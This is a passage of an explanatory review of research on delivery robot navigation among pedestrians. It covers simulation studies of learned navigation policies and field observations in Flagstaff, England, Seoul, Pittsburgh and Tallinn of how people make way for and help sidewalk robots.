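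In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) built more of the robot's courtesy into the scoring formula. Their robot's laser scanner sits at ankle height, where it detects a person as two separate shins and misses the shoes. They therefore gave their simulated pedestrians separate legs and feet. A policy trained with pedestrians modelled as round discs hit a person or an obstacle in 24.5 percent of tests, compared with 3.3 percent for the policy trained on legs.

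The formula rewards the robot for yielding. If someone is within 1.5 metres in a 90-degree wedge ahead, the robot gains points for slowing almost to a halt and loses points for driving on. Vaglio and colleagues also set penalties that assign blame. The robot loses 50 points for driving into a person ahead, 30 for hitting a wall, 9 for running out of time, and 3.5 if a person walks into it while it is stopped or touches it from the side or behind. A pedestrian falling over a stationary robot therefore carries a smaller penalty than a delivery that never arrives, although a robot that stops abruptly in someone's way may be largely responsible for the fall. The engineers chose these numbers by trial and error to balance the parts of the formula, without asking people whom they would blame.

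### The freezing robot problem

Early museum guide robots treated visitors as moving obstacles that would not react to the robot. Later robots forecast where each person would go, which exposed what Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called in 2010 the freezing robot problem. Forecasts become less certain further into the future, so within a few seconds one person's possible positions can cover much of a corridor. With several people, these areas leave no path that looks safe, so the robot stops even though the people around it keep walking.

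Better forecasts alone don't solve this. Two people, each 50 centimetres wide, walking side by side down a two-metre corridor leave a metre of free space. If that space is divided equally between the middle and the two sides, each gap is about 33 centimetres. A robot 57 centimetres wide coming the other way can't get through, even if it predicts both people's paths exactly, but it can if each person moves outwards by 12 centimetres.

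People in crowds constantly make room for one another like this. According to Mavrogiannis and colleagues, Trautman's solution was to build this cooperation into the robot's predictions, so that its forecast of each person depends on what everyone else does, including the robot. Much of the research since then has also joined prediction and planning. Some teams use game theory, others classify the ways people can weave past each other, and others let the robot work out the interaction through reinforcement learning.

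The calculations quickly become unmanageable. If seven people and robots in total each choose among eight directions at 20 moments over three seconds, there are 8^140 possible combinations. Mavrogiannis and colleagues report that a million samples drawn from each party's separate intentions still gave unsafe and inefficient plans. They argue that the problem also arises outside dense crowds, because a single person nearby can make a robot that ignores cooperation swerve too far or stop for no visible reason.

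Some planners are designed to avoid crowds. Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, trained a robot to predict when and where people gather, so that it could route around a poster session or a buffet. Their model treats crowding as a result of time and place, unaffected by the robot. That assumption is reasonable for choosing a corridor, but it doesn't help once the robot meets a person there.

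Assuming that people will cooperate can create the opposite problem. A robot designed to assume that people will step aside will get through more often, but only because they do the work of avoiding a collision. Retraining on data from a working fleet could strengthen that assumption.

### What simulated people do when a robot approaches

The recent systems differ in how far their simulated pedestrians cooperate.

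| System | People during training | People in simulated tests | Tests on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Share the avoiding with one another; unclear whether they avoid the robot | Same | A run past five people |
| Guo and colleagues | Social score depends on the ground, not on people's reactions | Follow their own routes without cooperating | 51 successes in 60 trials |
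| Wang and colleagues | Repeat their recorded movements | Repeat their movements in some tests, react in others | 19 successes in 20 trials |
| Vaglio and colleagues | Cannot see the robot | React to the robot | Several runs among five or six people |
| Xia and colleagues | Follow generated paths that take neighbours into account | Same | Two demonstrations |

Vaglio and colleagues trained their robot in "ghost mode", making it invisible to pedestrians so that it would have to learn to avoid them without their help. In the tests, the simulated pedestrians could see the robot and respond to it, and it reached its goal in 95.1 percent of runs. The team reports no tests in ghost mode, so some of that success may be due to the pedestrians stepping aside.

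To compare the assumptions directly, Wang and colleagues trained a second policy among pedestrians who moved away from the robot according to a social force model, the kind of hand-written formula used in the Taiwanese corridor studies. When tested among replayed people, who never make way, this policy hit a pedestrian in 21.1 percent of episodes, compared with 4.4 percent for the policy trained among replayed pedestrians, probably because it had learned to rely on people moving. But it also did worse in a separate simulator where pedestrians do react, reaching the goal in 58.1 percent of runs compared with 81.2 percent, which reliance on cooperation can't easily explain. Wang and colleagues think that real recordings preserve a variety of speeds and crossings that models of walking smooth out.

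Replayed pedestrians can also show some accommodation. The people in the videos were walking around someone with a camera and may have left room for that person. The simulated robot starts near the camera's position and heads for a point on the same route, so it may benefit from courtesies meant for the person filming.

On a physical four-legged robot, the policy trained on replayed recordings of people walking succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, while a standard planner succeeded in 8. With only 20 trials, the policy's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to 99 percent. In its one failure, the robot was limited to half a metre a second and could not get out of an approaching person's path in time. The people in these trials followed a script. On a real sidewalk, that person would probably have stepped aside, and the encounter would have counted as a success.

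### Changing the pedestrian population

Even if simulated pedestrians react, someone has to decide how much room they want, how readily they yield and how much of a hurry they are in. *PopNavShift* tests whether these decisions affect which robot looks best. A language model answered eight questions about meeting a robot for each of 600 invented personal profiles, with details such as patience, trust in technology and mobility needs. A fixed formula converted the answers into seven settings for a simulated pedestrian, including walking speed, preferred clearance and reaction time. The researchers grouped the profiles into eight overlapping populations, including people under time pressure, cautious people and people who distrust robots.

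The researchers tested three hand-written controllers with every population in the same 312 encounters, for a total of 7,488 runs. The reactive controller adjusts only when a conflict is imminent. The early-yielding controller pulls aside and waits, and the reciprocal one assumes that robot and pedestrian will both adjust. The researchers also ran each encounter without a robot to calculate how many seconds the robot added to each pedestrian's journey.

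The most tightly controlled comparison changed one detail in 202 profiles by giving everyone a deadline. This reversed the order of a pair of controllers in 8.6 percent of cases when they were ranked by the robot's travel time, 22.4 percent when ranked by average pedestrian delay, and 23.9 percent when ranked by the delay of the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians. The deadline reduced pedestrian delay with the reactive and reciprocal controllers but increased it with the early-yielding one. A company that tested its robots among people with time to spare could therefore choose the wrong policy for commuters, and might not be able to detect the mistake from its delivery times.

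Over all eight populations, no controller was best on every measure:

| Measure | Reactive | Early yielding | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Collisions with surroundings | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Average delay per pedestrian | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |

The reactive controller completed the most runs and delayed pedestrians the most. The early-yielding controller hit pedestrians about twice as often as the others, although its behaviour sounds the most polite. The choice of population mattered more where space was tight. A controller's average delay varied between populations by 2.23 seconds in passages 1.8 metres wide and by 0.50 seconds at 4.2 metres, although part of the difference arose because controllers failed more often in narrow spaces.

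A language model made up the populations in *PopNavShift*, and the researchers did not calibrate them against real people's movements. The simulated pedestrians are discs, so a person who needs mobility support may walk more slowly but takes up no more room than anyone else, and nobody walks in a group. The size of the effect also depends on the model of walking. In a smaller set of encounters, the ranking by average delay reversed in 10.5 percent of cases under the main model and 35.2 percent under another. All three controllers are hand-written, so the results are more about how engineers compare policies than about whether a learned norm holds under a distribution shift.

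### Success, collisions and social compliance

Researchers define a successful run differently. In Guo and colleagues' simulated tests, a run succeeds if the robot gets within three metres of its goal with fewer than three collisions, so it can hit two people on the way. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, a single collision ends the run, so comparing the two teams' success rates would be misleading.

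Collision rates are easier to interpret, although a robot can have a low rate because people move out of its way. The criterion can also be too strict for ordinary human walking. When Wang and colleagues sent the simulated robot along the exact paths of the people who had held the cameras, it registered a collision in 28 percent of episodes, mostly with pedestrians. The robot's size and errors in reconstructing the scenes probably explain part of this, but some walkers may have brushed past people at distances that nobody minds on a crowded street.

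"Social compliance" has no settled meaning. Guo and colleagues use it for the share of a route that lies on permitted ground, so a robot could score 100 percent while forcing every pedestrian off the sidewalk. Their system scored 82.5 percent and the best rival 36.1, but much of that gap arises because failed runs score zero and the rival failed more often. Among successful runs alone, the scores work out to about 96 and 76 percent. The team also measured how far its policy's direction differed from that of human operators, and took the small difference as evidence of alignment with "human social walking norms". The small difference shows that the policy chose similar directions to the operators, but not why the operators chose them.

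Vaglio and colleagues measure how often the robot stops when someone is close in front of it. A standard hand-written planner stopped in 64.5 percent of these moments, and the learned policy in 32.4 percent. But the standard planner also ran out of time in 20.1 percent of its runs, against 0.7 percent for the learned policy. The researchers suspect that the robot was sometimes freezing rather than yielding, a difference that a pedestrian facing a stopped robot would also find hard to see.

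*PopNavShift*'s measure of added delay comes closer to something a bystander might resent. But people tolerate some delays and object to much shorter ones, depending on whose turn they think it is. None of these measures captures a social norm, because none includes people's expectations of one another. The invented robot on the narrow sidewalk would do well on most of them even if the pedestrian thinks it should have waited, because it reaches its goal, hits nobody, stays on permitted ground and barely delays her.

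## Camera counts of encounters with delivery robots

A camera on a pole records whoever walks by, including people who are late, distracted or uninterested in robots. *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022) reports the most detailed published count of encounters with a working fleet. The fleet operates on the Flagstaff campus of Northern Arizona University, where Starship Technologies began delivering food with 30 robots in March 2019. In early autumn 2021, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues filmed ten busy paths on the campus for five days in clear weather. They reviewed 187 hours of the video, mostly from mealtimes and the breaks between classes.

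The reviewers noted each time the paths of a robot and a person crossed within about five seconds. They discarded encounters that people had started on purpose, which left 201. Of these, 169 involved pedestrians, 23 cyclists and nine other travellers, such as scooter riders. The researchers had no access to Starship's software, so they could describe what the robots did but could not connect it to a learned norm.

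### Measuring a near miss in seconds

Crashes are too rare to study easily, so traffic engineers often measure near misses instead. Post-encroachment time is the number of seconds between one traveller leaving a spot and another, on a crossing path, reaching it:

post-encroachment time = time the second traveller arrives − time the first traveller leaves

Suppose a robot crosses in front of a pedestrian. It leaves the spot where their paths cross at 4.0 seconds on the video clock, and she steps onto that spot at 5.2 seconds. The post-encroachment time is the gap between the two, 1.2 seconds. At an ordinary walking pace, she was about 1.7 metres from the spot when the robot left it.

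Gehrke and colleagues called an encounter dangerous at 1.5 seconds or less, moderate up to 3 seconds and normal above that. They took these thresholds from earlier traffic research, including a Montreal study of cyclists and turning cars, and they call the choice "somewhat subjective and arbitrary". A car at 30 kilometres an hour covers 12.5 metres in 1.5 seconds, but a pedestrian covers only about two, so someone walking two metres behind a friend is always within the "dangerous" range. The reviewers also kept the lower of two readings that differed by less than a second, which made the encounters look slightly more severe.

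By these thresholds, 40 of the 192 encounters with pedestrians or cyclists were dangerous, and 38 of the 40 involved pedestrians. Twelve of those had a post-encroachment time of zero. Northern Arizona University's news release, *Got robot delivery?*, describes all twelve as collisions. But Gehrke and colleagues also recorded zero when a person's body was directly above the robot, for example, if someone stepped over it. They don't say how many of the twelve were crashes.

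The site traffic counts give a rough idea of how common these encounters were. On average, about four robots and 100 pedestrians passed a camera every 15 minutes, or about 3,000 robot passages over the 187 hours. About one passage in 15 led to an encounter within five seconds, one in 80 to a dangerous conflict with a pedestrian, and one in 250 to a reading of zero. A robot that passed several cameras on one delivery was counted once at each.

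The encounters were concentrated where paths crossed. One site with three intersections had 55 of the 169 pedestrian encounters and 14 of the 38 dangerous ones, although its sidewalk was over six metres wide. The evidence is weaker for narrow paths, which Gehrke and colleagues also blame. The narrowest site, 2.1 metres wide, had twice as many pedestrians as the site with three intersections but only four pedestrian encounters, none dangerous. The researchers also did not keep sidewalk width in their final statistical model.

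### Who moved

The robot reached the crossing point first in 57 percent of the encounters. Adding up the researchers' figures for pedestrians shows how many swerved, slowed, stopped or sped up:

| Severity | Pedestrians who acted, robot there first | Pedestrians who acted, pedestrian there first |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 14 of 28 | 10 of 10 |
| Moderate | 22 of 36 | 15 of 18 |
| Normal | 21 of 31 | 31 of 46 |
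| All | 57 of 95 | 56 of 74 |

Of the 169 pedestrians, 113 (67 percent) did something to avoid the robot, and 105 of those swerved. Only 9 of the 23 cyclists did anything to avoid it.

The robots also gave way. Gehrke and colleagues don't tabulate the robots' actions separately, but subtracting the pedestrians' and cyclists' actions from the totals gives a good approximation. The robots reacted in roughly 60 percent of encounters, mostly by braking. When a person arrived first, the robot stopped about half the time and sometimes only slowed down. When the robot arrived first, it continued unchanged in more than half of the encounters and swerved in no more than about a dozen. The researchers say that robots arriving first in the more severe conflicts were more likely to swerve than to do nothing, but their totals rule this out.

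People therefore mostly went around, while robots mostly braked. The braking fits Starship's own description of its robots.

Encounters were more severe when the robot arrived first. Among encounters with pedestrians, 29 percent were dangerous when the robot arrived first, compared with 14 percent when the pedestrian did. The researchers' model gives a larger effect, with the odds of a more severe encounter nearly six times as high when the robot arrived first. But the model adjusts for whether the first to arrive swerved. Pedestrians usually did and robots seldom did, so the model in effect compares the robots with the few pedestrians who arrived first and didn't swerve, none of whom had a dangerous conflict.

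Gehrke and colleagues describe whoever arrived first as having initiated the conflict, which makes the robots sound more at fault than the measurements justify. The gap depends largely on what whoever arrives second does. A robot that arrives second often stops and waits, which lengthens the gap. A pedestrian can choose to walk close behind the robot, and half the pedestrians in the 28 dangerous conflicts where the robot arrived first took no evasive action. The researchers suggest that some hadn't noticed the robot, while others had seen it adjust or expected it to be out of the way in time. A short gap may therefore mean that a pedestrian was in danger or simply unconcerned.

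The researchers didn't measure how people on the same paths avoided one another, so their data on 113 pedestrians can't establish that people do most of the avoiding when they meet delivery robots. Two thirds of pedestrians might also swerve, slow or stop when another person crosses within five seconds. The gymnasium experiment by Vassallo and colleagues suggests that people yield more readily to a robot than to a person, but that robot never gave way, whereas Starship's robots often did.

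The sample leaves out encounters that never became close. Someone who saw a robot 15 metres away and crossed to the other side of the path accommodated it, but would not be among the 201. The counts also don't show who reacted first, so a pedestrian who strolls around a robot that has already stopped for her counts the same as one who jumps out of its way. Video does not show pedestrians' reasons for moving.

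### Comfort among people who had changed their path

In April 2022, Gehrke and colleagues surveyed 522 people at the two student unions where the robots picked up food. Nearly all were aged 18 to 24, and about three quarters had ordered from the robots. Sixty-one percent were comfortable or very comfortable sharing paths with the robots as pedestrians, and 12 percent were uncomfortable. Of the 268 people who rated sharing paths with them as cyclists, 28 percent were comfortable and 32 percent were uncomfortable.

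Seventy-one percent said they had changed their path because of a robot. Most of them apparently didn't mind much, which is consistent with the high comfort ratings. Fifty-seven percent of them were comfortable as pedestrians, compared with 73 percent of those who hadn't changed their path. However, the question covered any occasion since the robots arrived, so someone who had stepped aside once in three years gave the same answer as someone who did it every day.

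The survey also included short videos, filmed from a pedestrian's or cyclist's viewpoint, in which the person swerved about one or three seconds before they would have hit a robot. Respondents were generally comfortable with both pedestrian videos, though more were neutral about the later swerve. Those who had previously changed their path were less comfortable with the later swerve, even after the researchers accounted for general comfort around robots. Bad experiences may have made them wary, or wary people may change their path more often.

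Most of the people who gave these answers used the delivery service, so they benefited from the robots they stepped aside for. Shoppers who have never ordered from a robot may be less forgiving. The respondents were not asked who ought to give way, so the survey can't show whether stepping aside had become a norm on campus.

### Smaller counts in two Californian cities

There is less evidence about Serve's robots. Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, watched 25 pedestrians meet Serve robots in West Hollywood. Eleven veered, five stopped or slowed down, and nine did not noticeably react. The 64 percent who adjusted is close to the 67 percent in Flagstaff, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be from about 45 to 80 percent. The similarity may also be a coincidence, because Marohn did not limit the count to people whose paths crossed a robot's within five seconds, as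 the Flagstaff study did.

Marohn worked alone and does not explain how he chose the 25 encounters. He filmed people with their consent, which may have affected how they walked. Some of his figures are hard to reconcile. He reports that 64 percent of pedestrians were neutral and continued without significant adjustment, but 64 percent is also the share who veered, stopped or slowed. He reports an average deviation of two metres on sidewalks less than two metres wide, which would put many people in the street or against a building. Marohn describes pedestrians veering into the street on crowded sidewalks, but 25 observations are too few to show how often that happens.

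In October 2021, students in San José spent twelve hours following Kiwibots, small delivery robots with on-screen faces. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander 2022) reports that people moved around the robots far more often than the robots moved around people. The robots stopped and started seemingly at random, and pedestrians often stopped too, looked at the screen and edged around them. The students saw close calls but no collisions. Kiwibots relied heavily on remote operators at the time, so some of the hesitation may have come from a person or a slow connection rather than the robot's own policy.

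### Videos that bystanders posted

Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, analysed 117 TikTok videos of several makes of delivery robot. They found the videos in November 2022 by searching for "delivery robot" together with "lost" or "why". These search terms favour videos of robots in trouble, and people rarely post a video of a robot passing without incident. The sample can therefore show what kinds of things happen on a sidewalk, but not how often.

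The researchers counted 20 people who changed their path for a robot and eight who stopped for one. Robots needed help in 14 cases, and passers-by helped in 13 of them by pushing the robot, clearing obstacles or pressing the button at a crossing. But at least 11 of the 13 helpers were filming or knew they were being filmed, so they may have been less likely to walk past than someone alone with a stuck robot.

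People's remarks on camera show how they interpreted the robots, which the Flagstaff counts don't. One person filming a robot that had stopped with nothing in front of it said, "It sees me, so it stopped." Another, watching a robot turn back and forth, assumed they were in its way and moved. At an intersection, three out of five drivers stopped for a robot that was waiting for the road to clear. These are examples of the halting problem, in which people can't tell whether a stopped robot is yielding, waiting or stuck. A count of evasive actions would have recorded the drivers as giving way, although the robot was probably yielding to them.

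In another video, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way around a robot. Two commenters thought the robot should have given way to her. Yu and colleagues also found eight comments praising robots as polite for stopping or moving aside. These comments are closer to Bicchieri's normative expectations than comfort ratings are, because the commenters were judging what a robot ought to do. But ten of the study's 2,067 comments are too few to show that such expectations are widely shared.

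### Larger counts since 2025

For *PeRoI*, Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) recorded 18,669 walking paths over two weeks at two outdoor sites, a passage between office buildings and a campus plaza. No robot was present for 15,461 of these, so researchers can compare how people use the same ground with and without one, a comparison missing in Flagstaff. In the other recordings, the team labelled by hand whether each person avoided, ignored or approached the robot.

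However, only 260 of the paths involved a moving robot. It was a four-legged machine that an operator steered along a set route, and the team chose it because it had attracted the most people when standing still. A wheeled delivery robot might attract fewer people, and more might avoid it. Agrawal and colleagues wanted to study people walking towards a goal, so they also removed the paths of those who lingered or circled. This probably excluded some people who had stopped to watch the robot or wait for it to pass.

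City planners still have little field data on commercial fleets beyond the Flagstaff study. Tan and Guan, in *Under What Conditions Does Dedicated Space for Sidewalk Delivery Robots Outperform Shared*, call it the most systematic field observation available. They used its 201 encounters to calibrate a simulation of more than 5,000 combinations of sidewalk width, pedestrian traffic and robot traffic. Rules for shared sidewalks performed best in 46 percent of cases and a painted robot lane in 33 percent. The most effective rule made robots stop for any pedestrian within 1.5 metres to the side.

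On the narrowest sidewalk they simulated, 1.8 metres wide, that rule would make a robot stop for almost everyone it met. This counts as a safety improvement in their model, which doesn't simulate individual pedestrians, who might also stop or step into the road to get around the robot. Tan and Guan also credit the Flagstaff study with finding that faster robots had closer encounters, but the study didn't test this. Its 201 encounters took place over five days, on one campus, with the software Starship was running in 2021.

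## Researchers who followed delivery robots through the streets

The cameras in Flagstaff recorded people swerving, but not what they said as they swerved or what they had done for the robot half a minute earlier. Researchers who walk behind the robots can record some of this. In video ethnography, they film everyday encounters and replay them many times to work out who moved first, how the other responded and what each person seemed to expect next. In walk-along fieldwork, they accompany a robot through its working day, take notes and talk to the people it passes. Both methods include people the Flagstaff count left out, such as a shop worker who moves a stack of boxes before the robot arrives.

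Fieldwork can't show how often such things happen, because researchers choose revealing clips rather than a representative sample. In *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) describes giving up a plan to count people's reactions to Starship robots in Tallinn, because she was working alone and the total would have depended mostly on how many reactions she noticed. Fieldworkers also can't establish causes with much confidence, since they can't send the same robot past the same person at a different speed. And people may treat a robot differently when someone is following it with a camera.

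### Making way, second by second

In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) analysed about 12 hours of video from Milton Keynes and Northampton, England, where Starship's robots deliver groceries and coffee. Reeves and Cantarutti filmed on three days between August 2022 and March 2023. They either placed an order and followed the robot to the drop-off point or followed whichever robot they saw. Pelikan spent a week in Tallinn, partly to check whether the same things happened there.

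In one clip, a window cleaner stops work to make room for a robot coming along the pavement. A person would probably hurry through the gap, but the robot seems to slow down, perhaps because the gap is narrow. The cleaner says "Come on, then," then "hurry up", and gives the robot a little kick. The video shows that the cleaner had interrupted their work to let the robot through and was waiting for it to pass, but an incident form would record the kick as an attack on a robot. The cleaner may also have been performing for the researcher who was filming.

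Another encounter lasts about ten seconds. A restaurant worker is taking in a delivery and putting traffic cones around an open basement door in the pavement. As a robot approaches, he puts off placing a cone beside the hole and pulls his trolley back out of its way. The robot stops, then turns right, while he watches it and shifts his position. When it starts to roll forward, he pulls the trolley in further. The robot swings briefly left, then right again towards the trolley, so he pulls in the front end as well. Once the robot has enough room, he goes back to his cones, but he keeps looking round until it is past the trolley.

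Following a robot can be harder than meeting one head-on. In a third clip, a pedestrian is walking behind a robot and adjusting to its speed. The robot drives over some markings on the ground and brakes so sharply that its back wheels leave the pavement, though nothing visible is in its way. The pedestrian stops just in time, one arm out for balance. When the robot sets off again, the pedestrian moves left as if to overtake, but gets clear of it only when it stops at a crossing. Pelikan and her co-authors say they saw and experienced many such moments, though they give no number.

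Pelikan and colleagues argue from encounters like these that robots get through the streets because people make way for them. Two friends walking side by side fall into single file and squeeze past a lamppost. Someone else, caught between a robot and a post, twists sideways and lifts a bag out of the way. They do this without fuss, and a delivery log would record only that the robot arrived. Objects that couldn't make way held the robots up for longer. Wheelie bins on collection day stopped one robot for half a minute to more than a minute at a time, and scaffolding stopped another for about a minute.

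The clips show that people do this work and that some of it takes skill, but not that people do most of it. Starship's robots braked often in Flagstaff, and a robot that waits for a pedestrian makes a less interesting clip than one that nearly trips her. The word "grant" also suggests that people could have refused, which was hardly true of the person beside the lamppost. The researchers warn that accommodating a robot doesn't imply accepting it. They didn't study the remote operators, so they can't say what stopped the robot at the ground markings.

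### Seoul after the first year

Starship's robots had been in Milton Keynes for years, but many studies observe robots soon after they arrive, when people may be making way for them because they are unfamiliar. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) chose two districts of Seoul where delivery robots had been running for more than a year, so that the novelty would have had time to fade. One is a central business district with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day. The other is a newer area of offices and apartments on the edge of the city. The researchers spent a working week in each, following robots from the docking station to the customer and back.

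People consistently gave way in both districts, and the robots rarely moved aside first. When a person blocked its path, a robot sounded a car horn or played a recording of a polite female voice announcing a delivery and asking to get by. It stayed silent for dogs, banners, parcels and other robots. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026), a second paper on the two districts, adds that the robots steered around these obstacles. One robot honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor absorbed in a phone but silently went around a barking dog.

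Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege", an unspoken expectation that people, not robots, will give way. Whoever designed the horn evidently expected people to move when asked. But the researchers had no access to the robots' software, and an engineer could produce the same behaviour with one hand-written rule telling the robot to honk if the obstacle is a person. The robot would need training data to recognise a person, but not to decide who ought to give way. So the honking is poor evidence of a learned norm, even though it affected how people behaved.

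The same people who stepped aside for the robots also patted them and played with their antennas, though they kept their distance from one another. In the outer district, some people waiting for their food opened the lids of robots parked outside restaurants. Cheon and Shin conclude that there was no norm against touching a robot without permission. This is a little at odds with the idea of privilege, although people can give way to a vehicle and still feel free to touch it.

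Making way seems to have been more than a reaction to novelty, because people still did it after a year. Curiosity seems to have faded among those who worked on the street, who told the researchers that the robots didn't bother them. In the business district hardly anyone stopped to look, though people there were also in a hurry. They still made way, often at the last moment because the robots were only about knee-high and easy to miss.

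This is better evidence than a study from a robot's first month could provide, but the researchers have no observations from the early weeks to compare with, and they didn't follow the same individuals over time. With 650,000 people passing through the business district every day, some were probably meeting a robot for the first time. Attitudes also changed within a day. Office workers heading out to lunch complained that a robot was in the way, and on the way back some of them patted it, so a researcher who came only at noon would have found mostly irritation.

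Better evidence on how behaviour changes may come from Stockholm. Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments*, describe a two-year study of Sweden's first delivery fleet to run without attendants, on streets with narrow sidewalks, snow and long winter nights. So far they have mostly reported how they brought Starship, the city and the national regulator into the project, and what problems those partners foresee. They also report from their fieldwork that Christmas tree sellers got in the way of the robots' routes.

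### Attendants, shop staff and street workers

Cheon and Shin's second paper, which draws on more than 120 hours of fieldwork, describes how company employees did much of the work that kept Seoul's robots moving, without customers noticing. The employees followed the robots in ordinary clothes and face masks, and used phones and controllers to change routes, adjust speeds and deal with faults. In the morning they drove the robots by hand to their waiting places. When a customer came to collect an order, the attendant slipped into a nearby building and came out only if the customer got stuck. The researchers call this "staged autonomy".

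The attendants make it harder to interpret the finding that people gave way. If a robot kept going while a pedestrian stepped aside, either its policy or an attendant with the controller may have been steering it. A facility manager said he could recognise a test day by the young man walking behind the robot, which suggests that the robots sometimes ran without an attendant. But Cheon and Shin don't separate the encounters in which an attendant was steering from the rest.

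Staff at the participating shops took on work that delivery riders had done before. A rider walks in and picks up the order, but a café owner had to carry it outside and load it into the robot. Staff also had to watch an app that wasn't connected to their till and divide large orders among several robots. If they were slow to open the lid, the app kept beeping and then someone phoned. Some owners switched off robot orders at busy times. Others liked the robots because there was no longer an anxious rider waiting at the counter.

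People who worked on the street had learned the robots' timetable. A cargo driver knew that two robots came by together at lunchtime, and he briefly moved his cart aside for them. A shopkeeper had seen a robot wait at a parked bicycle until someone moved it. Passers-by mostly called the robots cute, but these workers preferred the Korean word *giteukhada*, which an older person might use to praise a child for managing an errand. A security guard looked at the robot's big eyes and remarked that it couldn't see sideways, so corners were the problem.

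Whether all this counts as labour depends partly on who does it. The attendants were paid to help the robots, and the shop staff were paid by someone who had agreed to the service. The cargo driver had made no such agreement, and the robots' operator didn't pay him for moving his cart. Each move took only a few seconds, but the robots came back every lunchtime.

### Kicks, rescues, children and dogs in Pittsburgh

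In the second half of 2021, the city of Pittsburgh let Kiwibot, the company whose robots the San José students had followed, run a pilot in three neighbourhoods. The robots weighed about 15 kilograms and were less than knee-high. Residents ordered only nine deliveries, according to *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023). Kiwibot therefore sent empty robots on another 1,400 simulated deliveries so that they would meet more people.

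Over 99 percent of the pilot's trips served no customer, so it was a field deployment only in a limited sense. Passers-by had no way of knowing this, though one construction worker complained that he had watched a robot go up and down the street all day without making a delivery, and he was very probably right. People who made way may have assumed that a neighbour was waiting for lunch, and they might have been less patient if they had known that the robot was empty.

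The city recorded 17 incidents involving third parties. Weinberg and colleagues list seven people kicking a robot, three flipping one over or throwing it into a dumpster, three acts of vandalism such as graffiti, a collision with a vehicle and another with someone sitting at a café. They don't describe the other two. The 17 incidents amount to about one in every 83 trips, counting both simulated and real deliveries. The true rate could well be higher, because the count includes only incidents that somebody reported. Given the case of the window cleaner in England, the seven kicks are also hard to interpret without seeing what came before them.

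Two of the researchers watched the robots for 25 hours and saw no collisions or near misses. But the company had chosen mostly wide or quiet sidewalks and kept the robots indoors in heavy rain and snow, so this is weak evidence about busier streets. The researchers did see robots get stuck. One dropped a front wheel into the verge. A woman stopped and inspected the wheels for about a minute, then spoke to the robot softly, lifted it out, patted it and walked on smiling. Another robot kept rolling up to a vacuum hose that lay across the sidewalk, turning round and coming back. A construction worker eventually picked up the hose and let a robot drive underneath.

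Many people didn't help. A man walking his dog photographed a stuck robot and left it there. In the last weeks of the pilot, the robots began sounding a siren and displaying "HELP ME" when they were in trouble. A woman talking on her phone went straight over to one, pushed it free with her foot and laughed. Weinberg and colleagues think the written message made people more willing to help, which seems likely, though they describe only a few cases.

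Children caused a different problem. A robot stopped within half a metre of a mother with four children, and the children gathered round it for more than a minute while she tried to get them moving. On another day, two boys pushed a robot about 60 centimetres, decided it was dead and ran off to block a second one, until a Kiwibot employee came over. Stopping protected children from a moving robot, but it also let them examine it in the middle of the sidewalk, where other pedestrians had to get around both the robot and the children.

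Dogs spread the disturbance further. A woman with two small dogs stopped to photograph a robot, and the dogs started to bark and lunge at it. She pulled them close and stepped into the street to get past. A cyclist swerved around her, and two pedestrians behind her slowed down while she decided where to walk. The robot had changed the movements of four people, but three of them were reacting to the woman and her dogs, so a camera count of conflicts with the robot might have missed them.

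### Stuck in the snow in Tallinn

Starship has its engineering office in Tallinn, where heavy snow regularly stops its robots. For *With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022), Dobrosovestnova watched the robots there for one to two hours on each of four days in December 2021. She saw five people help. Three freed a robot from snow by clearing a path with a foot or giving it a push, one lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and one pressed the button at a crossing. The streets were under heavy snow on two of the four days, so five people helping in at most eight hours would be a misleading guide to the rest of the year.

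She also collected 194 social media posts about the robots, mostly to find out what people thought they were doing when they helped. Several posts discussed what people ought to do. One person reproached someone for filming a struggling robot instead of helping it. Another asked what the etiquette was. Some thought people should leave a stuck robot alone, because engineers need to see failures in order to fix them. Others objected to doing unpaid work for a company, and one advised letting the robots rust.

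Dobrosovestnova argues that helping a robot can be both work and care. It is work because the company earns money from a delivery that a stranger helped complete. It can be care for the robot, which many people found endearing, or for the neighbour waiting for the food. She doesn't say which description is right, and little in the posts suggests that people in Tallinn had decided either.

Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* quotes a Facebook post in which the police described finding a robot that was stuck in the snow and that no pedestrian had helped. The robot freed itself just as an officer got out to assist, and the police then held up traffic while it crossed. "Let's be humane towards the robots, too," they wrote, and urged people to help robots across the street, apparently because they thought too few people were doing so.

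Between August 2022 and October 2023, Dobrosovestnova interviewed 15 passers-by in Tallinn and the English city of Cambridge, along with six Tallinn businesses that used the robots. Some passers-by had at first been afraid to touch a robot, and a woman she calls Sofia had worried about an electric shock. Another, Jelena, believed that helping had become more common after the media reported people doing it. If she is right, people may have learned from the reports to expect others to help, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, or they may have learned only that touching a robot was safe.

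Since 2017, Estonia has required drivers to yield to robots at designated crossings. But according to Dobrosovestnova, Starship programmed its robots not to cross when they detected headlights, so in Tallinn the driver and the robot sometimes both waited. Starship wrote this rule by hand, and the encounter is one of the few on the street where an outsider can identify the rule behind the robot's behaviour.

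### A norm of yielding, or walking around an obstacle

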